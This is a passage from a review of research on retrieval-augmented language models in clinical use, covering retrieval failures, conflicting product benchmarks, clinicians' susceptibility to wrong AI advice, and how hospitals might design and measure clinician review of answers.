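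Irrelevant passages seem to have caused some of the errors. GPT-4o called 400 mg the safest single dose of ibuprofen because a cited study had used that dose, although the study did not examine dose safety. For a question about whether poison ivy is contagious, the retriever returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama used them in its answer. Overall, 94.0% of Llama's statements that cited a relevant passage were true, compared with 85.3% of those that cited an irrelevant one. GPT-4o's figures were closer together, at 97.1% and 95.2%.

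When the retriever found no support for an essential fact, Llama was more likely to omit that fact than when it answered without retrieval. Its completeness on these facts was 39.4% with retrieval and 46.7% without, so it left out some facts that it could state unaided. Because the comparison uses the same facts, harder questions are a less likely explanation, but it does not prove why the model left the facts out.

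Kim and colleagues then tried two fixes. In query reformulation, the model first answers without retrieval, and the system searches with the reasoning from that answer instead of the original question. In evidence filtering, a small model trained on the experts' judgments removes passages that look irrelevant. The researchers tested the combination on new questions with nine models. The table gives the accuracy of five of these models, averaged over five sets of medical exam questions.

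| Model | No retrieval | Standard retrieval | With both repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9% | 56.0% | 60.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.0% | 66.7% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4o | 75.7% | 75.8% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.2% | 76.2% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5% | 79.9% | 81.5% |

The repairs improved on standard retrieval for all nine models. Llama-3.1-8B gained 3.9 points over no retrieval with filtering alone, 4.8 with reformulation alone and 6.6 with both. But GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B, the two strongest models, still did best with no retrieval, and GPT-4o's half-point gain could be due to chance. With the repairs, GPT-5.4 scored one point lower than it did without retrieval, which could also be due to chance, but its 2.6-point loss with standard retrieval almost certainly was not. On 1,278 published clinical cases from JAMA, GPT-5.4's accuracy was 85.4% without retrieval, 80.4% with standard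 retrieval and 84.4% with the repairs.

Reformulation can misdirect the search because it relies on the model's first guess. In one child's case, the model guessed parvovirus, searched for that and never found the evidence for the correct diagnosis, the tick-borne infection ehrlichiosis. Even with both repairs, 36.3% of the passages cited in a sample of the JAMA cases were irrelevant. Dermatologists also reviewed 40 real consultations in which Llama-3.1-8B had suggested diagnoses. Under each of the three set-ups, the model missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in six of them. A hospital could not have detected these problems from the improved exam scores alone.

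### Better results with guidelines

Retrieval did much better in a German test. For *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 questions from the national guideline on cancer of the oral cavity. Five models answered them with and without passages from that guideline. An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 5, flagged hallucinations in 42% of answers without retrieval and 4% with it. Hallucination was defined broadly and included claims that contradicted the reference answer. With retrieval, accuracy rose by an average of 0.64 points on a five-point scale. The three weaker models improved clearly, but the gains for DeepSeek and GPT-5 were not statistically significant.

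Three surgeons also graded the answers. The researchers tried to blind them to which answers had used the guideline by removing citations that would give this away. When asked to guess, however, the surgeons were right in 98.5% of 1,498 guesses, so the blinding had failed. Vollmer and colleagues therefore gave more weight to the retrieval logs and to the judge's hallucination flags. The logs show that the retriever usually found the right section (recall in the top five passages was 92%), but not that the answers were correct. The judge received the same text as the surgeons, so its flags may also have been affected by cues to which answers used retrieval. The researchers had validated the judge against those surgeons, and they acknowledge that this cannot rule out the same bias.

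In their first round of grading, the surgeons flagged hallucinations in 7.3% of the answers from a custom version of ChatGPT with the guideline uploaded, and in 1.3% to 10.0% of the answers from four models without it. Mistral Small had the 1.3% rate, but the judge later put its rate without retrieval at 36%. Vollmer and colleagues do not consider the two rounds comparable. Even so, a gap that large suggests that the measured rate depends heavily on the grader, and the direction of the improvement is more credible than its size.

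In one check, they gave DeepSeek the correct guideline section by hand, and the judge then found no hallucinations and rated its accuracy at 4.96 out of 5. Hospital staff can usefully run the same check when their system gives a wrong answer. If the right passage corrects the answer, the fault is in the corpus or the retriever, and if the answer is still wrong, the model is misreading its source.

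Lewis and colleagues' NICE system covered 300 guidelines, split into 10,195 passages. Its best retriever put the right passage in the top ten for 99.1% of 7,901 test questions. But a language model had written each question from the passage the retriever was supposed to find, so every question had an answer in the corpus, and many probably shared wording with their source passage.

On 70 hand-picked questions, the faithfulness of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 34.8% without retrieval to 99.5% with it. Faithfulness measures whether the guideline passage supports what an answer says, so an unaided answer can score low and still be medically correct. Seven clinicians then graded the retrieval system with GPT-4.1 and with o4-mini. They rated the GPT-4.1 version 98.7% accurate, but on average each clinician judged one of its 70 answers unsafe, and three of the o4-mini version's. Most of these answers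 were unsafe because they left something out, such as part of the criteria for cancer screening. The automated grading did not measure completeness, so a system could score nearly 100% for faithfulness and still give unsafe answers.

### Why the results differ

The corpus is one likely reason. Kim and colleagues' retriever searched tens of millions of articles and passages, while the German system searched a single guideline and so could not retrieve text about a comic-book character. But a smaller corpus is not always better. When Kim and colleagues restricted retrieval to textbooks, clinical reference articles and guidelines, the two Llama models were less accurate on the JAMA cases than they were without retrieval. Retrieval from the full corpus made them more accurate.

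The questions also differed. In both guideline tests, the corpus was known to contain the answers. A third of the German questions were about the strength of a recommendation or its evidence, which a model is unlikely to know without reading the guideline. The corpus was not guaranteed to contain answers to the patient and exam questions, and strong models had already learned much of the medicine those questions covered.

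That also explains why the benefit of retrieval depends on the base model. Weaker models have more gaps for retrieval to fill, and their accuracy improved more in both Kim and colleagues' tests and the German one. A bad passage can still mislead a strong model, but retrieval can also make it hallucinate less. GPT-5's hallucination rate, as scored by the judge, fell from 28% to 4% with the German guideline.

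Finally, the graders measured different things, so all three results can be correct. Kim and colleagues' graders compared each statement with an expert answer or established medical knowledge. Vollmer and colleagues graded answers against the guideline, so a model that followed another country's guideline could lose marks for sound advice. The NICE faithfulness score measured only whether the source text supported the answer.

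None of these studies varied all four factors, so we don't know how much each one contributed. But retrieval will probably help a hospital most when the corpus is current and limited and clinicians ask questions that it answers. Questions about local protocols and patient charts need retrieval because no model learned those documents in training. Kim and colleagues point out that benchmarks rarely include such questions. They also tested only systems that search once, while systems like Scout search in several rounds. For general medical knowledge, a strong model may gain little accuracy from retrieval. The main benefit of retrieval would then be to give the doctor a source to check, which requires much better citations than Kim and colleagues found.

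### Two product tests with opposite results

Two 2026 studies compared OpenEvidence with general-purpose models and reached different conclusions about which was better. The first began as a 2025 preprint by Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*. The final version, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, compared two clinical tools (OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI) with three general-purpose models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2).

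Gemini scored 97.4% on MedQA's exam-style questions, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. OpenEvidence has announced a perfect score on the same benchmark, so results can vary with the version and set-up even on an exam with fixed answers. The gap was wider on HealthBench, a set of health conversations, each with its own scoring guide. GPT scored 88.0%, Gemini 79.3% and Claude 77.0%, against 62.6% for OpenEvidence and 61.3% for UpToDate.

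The study changed considerably during peer review. One reviewer wrote that the first version contained "fundamental flaws", according to the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026). Three AI models had graded the benchmark answers, and reviewers objected that general-purpose models had trained on the answers to the benchmark's public questions, according to the medical publisher JMIR. In response, the researchers added 100 real questions from physicians. Three physicians from a panel of 12 graded each answer without knowing which system had written it.

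The general-purpose models also outperformed the clinical tools on that test. The abstract excerpt in Marginal Revolution's *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks* (2026) adds that the clinical tools did about as well as the AI summaries in Google Search. According to The Medical Republic's *Ouch:LLMs start beating the doctor grade knowledge bots*, the graders flagged 52 errors for OpenEvidence, including safety-critical omissions and disorganised answers, and UpToDate refused to answer one in five of the real questions. A refusal lowers a usefulness score, but it may be the safest response when the corpus doesn't contain an answer.

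Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. Their dataset, Real-POCQi, contains 620 questions that physicians had sent to OpenEvidence. In each comparison, a physician in the matching specialty saw two unlabelled answers and said which was better. A system's win difference is the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. For accuracy, this was +24.7 points for OpenEvidence, −1.5 for Claude Opus 4.8, −2.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and −21.1 for GPT-5.5. OpenEvidence also came first for clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness.

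| | Nature Medicine study | Real-POCQi study |
|---|---|---|
| Real questions | 100, from an institution's own ChatGPT service | 620, from OpenEvidence |
| Physician graders | 12, at one institution | 149, in 36 US states |
| Match between grader and question | None known | By specialty |
| Method | Score each answer separately on a four-point scale | Choose between two answers |
| Better-rated systems | General-purpose models | OpenEvidence |

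The details of the Nature Medicine study in this table come from Feng and colleagues, who had an interest in defending their own result. They note that clinicians may ask ChatGPT and OpenEvidence different questions. Each study took its real questions from one kind of system, and that kind performed better.

Yet the source of the questions cannot fully explain the disagreement. Feng and colleagues also used 187 HealthBench questions, and their physicians preferred OpenEvidence on these too, with a win difference of 14.1 points for accuracy. In the other study, OpenEvidence scored far below all three general-purpose models on HealthBench. Both studies included Gemini 3.1 Pro. Physicians chose between answers in Feng and colleagues' study, while AI models graded them in the other, so the grading method probably accounts for much of the disagreement, although OpenEvidence may also have changed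 between the tests.

OpenEvidence had a direct interest in the second study. It supplied the questions, ran the survey and emailed 12,000 physicians, of whom 214 (1.8%) responded and 149 finished. About half of the graders had OpenEvidence accounts. OpenEvidence's advantage was smaller among graders without accounts but did not disappear. Feng and colleagues say they are not affiliated with the company, but two of them, Patel and Jena, wrote the JAMA study of OpenEvidence's use with three OpenEvidence employees. However, Feng and colleagues fixed their analysis in advance and published the questions, answers and ratings, so critics can check them. They note that the real questions in the Nature Medicine study are not yet public.

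OpenEvidence in turn accused the Nature Medicine researchers of benchmark contamination, misrepresented metrics and an undisclosed conflict of interest, according to *OpenEvidence vs ChatGPT and the Frontier Models*, a post by iatroX, another vendor. The contamination accusation resembles the peer reviewers' objection and applies to the public benchmarks, but it does not explain the result on the 100 real questions.

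The Real-POCQi ratings also measure preference more than verified accuracy. Physicians took a median of 127 seconds to submit a comparison, which is not enough time to open and read many sources. Those in the main analysis saw no citations, although they were asked which answer had better sources and was easier to verify. Agreement between graders on verifiability was close to chance (a weighted kappa of 0.09). Results were similar in a smaller group that did see citations. Answer length also mattered. Every system had a positive win difference for accuracy when its answer was the longer of the two, and GPT-5.5's answer was the shorter one in 83.4% of its comparisons.

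A win also doesn't measure how often an answer is dangerous, since a physician can prefer the better of two bad answers. The comparison didn't test retrieval against no retrieval either, because the general-purpose models could search the web. Neither study scored the passages behind the answers, so the results don't show why one system did better. A hospital would learn more by testing systems on 50 of its own questions than from the main result of either study.

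### Testing a product that hides its passages

Most vendors show the answer and its citations but not everything the retriever returned. Without the full list of retrieved results, the hospital cannot calculate Precision@k, Miss@k, Coverage@k or citation recall. It can still measure factuality, completeness, citation precision and citation support.

Testers can also count how many essential facts the cited passages support. In Kim and colleagues' test, the passages GPT-4o cited covered 30.6% of the facts, while all the retrieved passages covered 40.7%. The retriever therefore finds at least as many facts as the citations cover. If citation coverage is low, the doctor cannot verify the answer from its sources, but testers cannot tell from that figure alone whether the retriever missed the facts or the model did not cite them.

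Some well-chosen questions can narrow down the cause:

- Ask about a guideline that changed last month, or an article that its journal has retracted. An old answer suggests that the corpus is out of date.
- Ask the same question in several wordings, for example with "apixaban" and then "Eliquis". If an important source appears for only one of them, the search is probably at fault.
- Paste the missing passage into the question, as the German researchers did, to tell a failed search from a misread source.
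- Ask something that no source in the corpus can answer, and see whether the system admits it.

A system that searches patient records allows a stricter test, because the hospital can create fictional patients in a test copy of its record software. Staff could put a weight of 58 kg in a nursing note and 64 kg in an older clinic letter, or mention a serious drug reaction only in an entry dated four years ago. Because they know where each fact is, they can check whether the system finds it even if they have no access to the retriever.

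The hospital usually cannot switch off retrieval in a commercial product to see whether it helps. It can put the same questions to a general-purpose model, but this shows only which tool gives better answers, not why. A hospital with a contract can also ask the vendor for a log of the passages retrieved for the test questions only. The vendor could provide this log without revealing how its ranking works, and the hospital could use it later to check whether a promised repair had fixed the search or only changed the wording of the answer.

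## How well clinicians catch wrong answers

Product tests score a system's answers, but in use a clinician reads the answer before acting on it. Every tier of review depends on the clinician noticing a good share of the errors. The 60% share used in the earlier calculation of undetected errors was only an assumption. Experiments in which clinicians receive wrong advice suggest that the real share can be much lower and depends partly on what the system shows beside its answer.

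### Measuring clinician review

To measure review, researchers need to know which answers were wrong and what the clinician would have decided alone. The most informative design records a first judgment, shows the system's answer and then records a final decision. It gives three measures:

- **Accuracy with right advice:** the share of final decisions that are correct when the system's answer is correct.
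- **Accuracy with wrong advice:** the share of final decisions that are correct when the system's answer is wrong.
- **Abandonment rate:** among cases where the clinician's first judgment was correct and the system's answer was wrong, the share in which the clinician gave up the correct judgment.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) used this design to test CORA, a retrieval-augmented dermatology system that cites its sources. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each question, they saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could then change their own. The researchers planted no errors, so the physicians saw only the mistakes CORA made on its own.

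Over 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed level and one got worse. The published counts also allow a split by whether CORA was right:

| CORA's answer | Decisions | Correct alone | Correct after seeing CORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 473 (73.4%) | 577 (89.6%) |
| Wrong | 92 | 48 (52.2%) | 31 (33.7%) |
| All | 736 | 521 (70.8%) | 608 (82.6%) |

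When CORA was wrong, the physicians did considerably worse with it than without it. The average still rose because CORA was right seven times out of eight. If p is the share of right answers, then

overall accuracy = p × (accuracy with right advice) + (1 − p) × (accuracy with wrong advice)

For CORA, this average is 0.875 × 89.6% + 0.125 × 33.7%, or 82.6%. Right advice raised the physicians' accuracy by about 16 points, and wrong advice lowered it by about 18. At those rates, a system would raise average accuracy if it were right more than about 53% of the time. A rise in the average is therefore weak evidence that physicians are catching errors, and it becomes weaker as systems improve because wrong answers count for less of the average.

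When the physician was initially right and CORA was wrong, the physician abandoned the correct judgment in 17 of 48 cases (35.4%). When the physician was initially wrong and CORA was right, the physician did not adopt the right answer in 61 of 171 cases (35.7%). CORA alone would have scored 87.5%, higher than the physicians scored with its help.

Most studies report only average performance. Chanda and colleagues cite a systematic review in which over 95% of 519 studies of language models in health care used accuracy as the main measure. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, included a group that worked with retrieved reference material. Their 250 physicians wrote treatment plans that scored 53.4 out of 100 unaided, 61.1 with the retrieved material and 66.3 with a fuller AI tool. Those gains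 are useful, but the scores don't show what the physicians did when the material was misleading.

### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

Physicians were much more likely to keep a correct judgment when they thought CORA's citations did not support its wrong answer. Of the 48 cases where a correct physician met a wrong answer, the physician judged that none of the cited passages supported it in 25, and kept the correct judgment in 23 of those (92.0%). In the other 23 cases, the physician judged that at least one passage supported the wrong answer, and kept the correct judgment in only eight (34.8%). Apparent support also helped physicians accept good advice: those who were wrong switched to CORA's right answer in 76.9% of cases when they saw support for it and in 34.0% when they did not.

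It was reasonable to rely on the citations. On the questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians found a supporting passage, and 65.8% of the time when they did not. But about one "supported" answer in 14 was wrong. A passage can name the right disease and drug without containing the fact needed to answer the question. In the apixaban example, a hurried reader could mistake the leg-clot dosing for support.

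The comparison rests on 48 decisions, so the percentages are rough, with 95% confidence intervals of 17% to 53% with apparent support and 79% to 100% without it. The researchers also did not vary the citations at random. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and a physician who already found the answer persuasive may have read the passages more generously. No group saw CORA's answers without citations, so the study cannot show that citations did more harm than the answers alone would have.

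Some features of the experiment probably made the physicians more careful than they would be at work. They had to rate every passage, and the software highlighted the relevant sentences. They did not see where a passage came from, whereas a clinician using a commercial product may see the name of a trusted journal. They also committed to an answer before seeing CORA's, while a doctor who asks OpenEvidence a question often has no firm answer yet. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which people, including physicians, deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation first.

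On the other hand, a real patient provides information that can contradict a bad answer, unlike a written exam question. The researchers also drew the questions only from the 45.5% of the question bank for which CORA classified its retrieved evidence as sufficient, so the results provide little evidence about how physicians respond when the search has plainly failed.

### Experiments with deliberate errors

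Planting errors lets researchers control how many there are and who sees them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could use conventional resources and, if they chose, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

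Blinded graders gave the physicians with error-free advice a mean score of 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning and those with flawed advice 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Accuracy on the top-choice diagnosis was 90.5% with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points. These averages include the three cases without errors, so the drop in scores on the flawed cases was probably about twice as large. Consulting ChatGPT was voluntary, and about 70% of the participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

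Every participant had taken the course, so the trial could not measure whether training helps. It does show that 20 hours of training is not enough, and the required course for Scout takes about 11 minutes, according to Yeh and colleagues. The trial did not test retrieval or citations. The tendency to accept a fluent answer when better sources are available carries over to retrieval-augmented systems, but the size of the effect does not, because a hospital would not keep using a product that was wrong half the time.

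Both groups in the Pakistan trial had AI advice, so the trial does not compare flawed advice with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that comparison from a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Wrong recommendations made them significantly less accurate than they were unaided.

Experience offers some protection against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. This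 experiment did not involve retrieval or citations either.

Less experienced physicians may gain the most from a system and also be the most exposed to its errors. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, model-generated diagnoses helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and biased output removed much of the benefit. This is a concern for literature systems because clinicians often consult them on questions outside their own field.

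Experiments with error rates of 30% or 50% are efficient but unrealistic. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a crossover trial of an image-reading model that displayed a wrong prediction in only 120 of 5,264 assisted observations (2.3%). Twelve observations met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting an erroneous prediction. That is 0.2% of all observations but about 10% of the wrong predictions, and the 10% is the figure to compare with other studies of review. It is far better than the results with planted errors, perhaps because the pathologists could check each prediction directly against the slide. A doctor who reads a chart summary does not have the whole record in view in the same way.

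Two studies from 2023, earlier than most of these experiments, raised doubts about whether explanations help. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) describe both in *AI Consilium*. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians diagnosed written cases with AI recommendations. Systematically biased recommendations lowered their accuracy, and adding visual explanations did not remove the effect. In a study by Umerenkov and colleagues, explanations written by a language model made physicians agree more with the diagnoses presented, although the explanations contained errors.

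Unlike a visual explanation, a citation leads to a text that may flatly contradict the answer. Jabbour's study did not involve retrieval or citations, and it doesn't predict how large the effect would be for RAG. But it gives reason not to assume that a display meant to help people question a system will actually help them do so.

### Duke's trial of Scout

Duke's trial came closer to daily work because it used real patients' charts. Gao, Balu and colleagues, in *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, enrolled 20 physicians, trainees, nurses and other staff in seven specialties. Each worked through ten charts, five with Scout and five with the record software alone, in random order. The tasks included preparing a case for a tumour board, where specialists meet to plan cancer treatment. When using Scout, participants were told to verify their work, either in Scout or in the record.

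Tasks took an average of 6.03 minutes with Scout and 9.67 minutes without it, a reduction of 37.6%. These averages are geometric means, which reduce the influence of a few very slow cases. Senior physicians scored the finished work from 0 to 10 without knowing how the participant had produced it. The trial tested whether the quality of work done with Scout was noninferior, meaning worse by no more than a set margin of half a point.

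| Quality measure | Difference with Scout | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.20 | −0.20 to +0.61 |
| Completeness | +0.84 | +0.44 to +1.24 |
| Relevance | +0.05 | −0.33 to +0.43 |

All three intervals stay above −0.5, so Scout passed. The result applies to the clinician and Scout together, which is what matters to the patient. It does not measure how many errors Scout made or how many the participants caught.

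Suppose 2% of finished summaries contain a material error. Scout might have made errors in 2% of its drafts and users caught none of them, or it might have made errors in 10% of its drafts and users caught 80% of them. Both cases would get the same score in a trial. But if users later became too busy to check, the error rate would stay at 2% in the first case and rise to 10% in the second.

An average score can also hide a rare but serious mistake. If one Scout case in a hundred contained a mistake that cut its score from 9 to 2, the mean would fall by only 0.07. The participants produced about 100 pieces of work with Scout, too few to rule out such mistakes or measure how often they occur.

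A check of all 187 claims in five of Scout's outputs against the charts found none that Scout had invented. Six claims were unsupported as cited. Two of these were true but lacked a proper citation, and the other four had problems such as relying on an outdated note when a newer one contradicted it, or listing a symptom in the wrong category. Claims in the same output are not independent, so 187 overstates the effective sample size. Counting by output, zero out of five is compatible with fabrication in up to 45% of outputs (the one-sided 95% limit).

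This check covered what Scout wrote, while the blinded physicians scored what the participants submitted. Comparing the two for the same cases would have shown which of Scout's errors the participants removed, giving a catch rate on real charts. Gao and colleagues report no such comparison, and they did not plant any errors.

Participants reported much less mental demand and effort with Scout, but rated their own performance slightly worse (by 4.8 points out of 100). Blinded graders did not rate it worse. Gao and colleagues suggest that people feel less sure of material they did not find themselves. This slight doubt could be useful if it makes people check the material, but it may fade as they get used to the tool.

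### Whether clinicians check the citations

Nobody seems to have published how often clinicians open citations in live use. Duke's analysis of its Scout logs doesn't include a rate for opening evidence cards. This gap is surprising because the case for citations as a safeguard depends on clinicians opening them.

Evidence on how long checking takes is indirect. The five Scout outputs that Duke checked by hand contained an average of 37 claims. At ten seconds a claim, checking them all would take more than six minutes, longer than the average participant spent on the whole task, including writing the prompt and waiting for the answer. Unless those five outputs were unusually long, the participants must have checked only some of the claims or checked very quickly. In the CORA study, the researchers allowed 20 to 30 minutes for 16 questions, or less than two minutes each. In that time, participants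 had to answer the question without help, read up to five highlighted passages, rate them and decide again. A clinician who has to open a full guideline and find the right page will need longer.

Citations can also raise trust when nobody reads them properly. Chanda and colleagues point to earlier research in which people trusted a model's answers more when the answers included citations, even randomly selected ones. The participants were not experts and reported their trust without making clinical decisions, so the finding may not fully apply to doctors.

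*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify. Citations make verification easier, so they should reduce deference on the claims they cover. By the same reasoning, deference should be strongest for omissions, which citations do not reveal.

### A primary care trial in Kenya

The largest of these trials followed real patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 Kenyan clinics to work with or without a tool called AI Consult. Clinical officers hold a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. As an officer filled in the patient's record, GPT-4o reviewed the entries and displayed a green, yellow or red signal with advice. The prompt was designed to keep that advice in line with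 Kenyan guidelines, but the researchers describe no retrieval or citations.

Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of the 4,693 patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the 4,654 in the control group. Failure included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, unplanned emergency care and harmful errors such as a missed diagnosis. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77), but the 95% confidence interval (0.55 to 1.08) is consistent with no effect. Reviewers attributed none of the 33 deaths and hospital admissions to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting a modest difference in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

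Officers with the tool kept better records, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. According to Agweyu and colleagues, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), a study of 39,849 visits in the same clinics, had already linked an almost identical tool to fewer diagnostic and treatment errors. Better diagnoses and treatment plans may take longer than 14 days to affect patients, or their effect may be too small for the trial to detect.

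A panel of physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 716 of the officers' decisions unjustified. It rated only 82 alerts below "mostly safe", so at least 634 of the unjustified decisions concerned good advice, and the usual mistake was probably failing to follow it. The adherence figures cover all 1,000 alerts together, so they do not show how often the officers caught the 42 bad ones.

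This looks like the reverse of automation bias, and the way the advice arrived may partly explain it. AI Consult interrupted officers with criticism they had not requested, whereas a doctor who types a question into a literature system wants the answer. The Kenyan result is still a useful check on the planted-error experiments, because reviewers who distrusted everything would score very well on those.

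*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports another randomised trial in real care, which looked for signs that specialists were copying a model's assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish notes by specialists who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who did not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the test would not detect a doctor who accepted one wrong suggestion in fifty.

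### How many errors remain

Suppose a system gives 10,000 answers and 4% contain a material error. That is 400 errors. If clinicians catch 60% of them, 240 disappear and 160 remain. The result depends as much on the clinicians as on the system:

| Answers with a material error | Share caught | Errors caught | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 60% | 240 | 160 |
| 4% | 34% | 136 | 264 |
| 2% | 60% | 120 | 80 |
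| 2% | 20% | 40 | 160 |

The 34% comes from the CORA study, where 31 of 92 decisions with a wrong answer ended correctly. Physicians who were correct at the start kept their judgment 65% of the time. The overall rate is lower because in 44 of the 92 cases the physician was also wrong at the start, and none of those ended correctly. The catch rate might be higher in a clinic than on an exam question, because a doctor who suspects an error can look further or ask a colleague.

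The last row shows that if a system's error rate halves but clinicians check less and their catch rate drops from 60% to 20%, just as many wrong answers get past them. Nobody has shown a drop of that size in live use, but a hospital that measures only the system's accuracy would not notice one.

Errors that survive review also tend to be the ones with a citation that seems to support them. Suppose half of the 400 wrong answers have such a citation, and clinicians resist 35% of those and 92% of the rest, the rates found for physicians whose first judgment was correct. About 130 errors with a persuasive citation and 16 without one would survive, so nearly nine in ten of the remaining errors would have one. A second reviewer who relied on the same citation would probably miss those errors too.

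If clinicians also reject 5% of the 9,600 correct answers, they discard 480, twice the number of errors they catch. Each rejection takes time, and some lead to a worse decision.

A hospital needs its own catch rate to use this arithmetic, but errors accumulate slowly in ordinary use. An audit of 500 answers with a 4% error rate would find about 20 errors. If clinicians had caught 12 of them, the estimated catch rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from 36% to 81%. Planting 100 errors in the charts of fictional patients would narrow the interval to roughly 50% to 70% without exposing real patients to them. Clinicians who know they are being tested will probably check more carefully than usual, which would make the estimate optimistic.

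## Designing clinician review

How many wrong answers clinicians catch depends partly on how the hospital organises the checking. The hospital decides whether clinicians check answers before or after anyone acts on them, and whether they check every answer or only some. It also decides whether the checker is the user or a second clinician, and whether the clinician records a judgment before seeing the system's answer or starts from that answer.

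| Option | In its favour | Cost | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before action | The reviewer can stop an error before it reaches the patient | Delay | Approvals within seconds, or a growing queue |
| Afterwards | No delay, and the reviewer may know how the patient did | Too late for that patient | The same fault recurs between reviews |
| Every answer | Covers faults that nobody expected | Many hours, and tired reviewers | Reviewers approve nearly everything, including planted errors |
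| Selected answers | More time for each risky answer | Errors outside the selection | Complaints or random samples reveal errors that the selection missed |
| The user | Knows the patient and can ask questions | Often hurried, and may already believe the answer | Users rarely open a source or change an answer |
| A second clinician | Has no stake in the first decision | Staff time, and less knowledge of the patient | The two almost always agree, or each relies on the other to check |
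| Own judgment first | Gives the clinician something to compare with the answer | Extra time, and attachment to a wrong first idea | Blank or token entries, or rejection of good advice |
| System's answer first | Faster, and can suggest something the clinician had not considered | Pulls the clinician towards the answer | Decisions match the system even when it is wrong |

A hospital can combine these options. Doctors might check every answer they use, while a pharmacist signs off on only the doses of high-risk drugs. Reviewing answers after they have been used cannot protect the patient concerned, so on its own it suits only uses where an error would do minor harm.

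A second clinician adds most by reading the question and the chart before reading the model's answer. Even then, it may not be clear who is right when there is a disagreement. Bokov and colleagues cite research on human second opinions in which a repeat review changed the diagnosis or treatment, but researchers could not always tell which opinion was more accurate. The hospital therefore needs a rule for disagreements, such as asking a third clinician.

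### Whether the clinician or the AI goes first

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, randomised 70 US physicians to see a customised GPT-4's opinion either before or after forming their own. The system could also compare the two opinions and comment on where they differed. The physicians had an hour for up to six written cases based on real patients, and blinded graders scored their work.

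Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when the AI gave a second opinion and 85% when it gave its opinion first. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points), and the trial was designed to detect a difference of ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

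That result seems to favour showing the AI's answer first, although the AI scored 87% alone, so anything that drew physicians towards its answers would tend to raise their average. The researchers did not plant errors, and the trial doesn't show which order is safer when the AI is wrong. In the second-opinion group, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after physicians saw the AI's answer. The researchers could count those 12 cases only because the physicians had recorded a first judgment.

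The trial had no separate control group. The 75% comes from the second-opinion group's first answers, so some of that group's improvement may come from taking a second look. Everett and colleagues call their findings exploratory. The physicians also worked from written cases and did not have to question or examine a patient.

The order also affected the AI's answers. Physicians in the second-opinion group pasted their own answers into the system along with the case. In a sample of 29 of these cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% in 29 cases where the AI went first. Because a second opinion that repeats the first is of little use, it would probably be better for clinicians to write down their judgment where the system cannot read it and send only the question, though Everett and colleagues did not test this.

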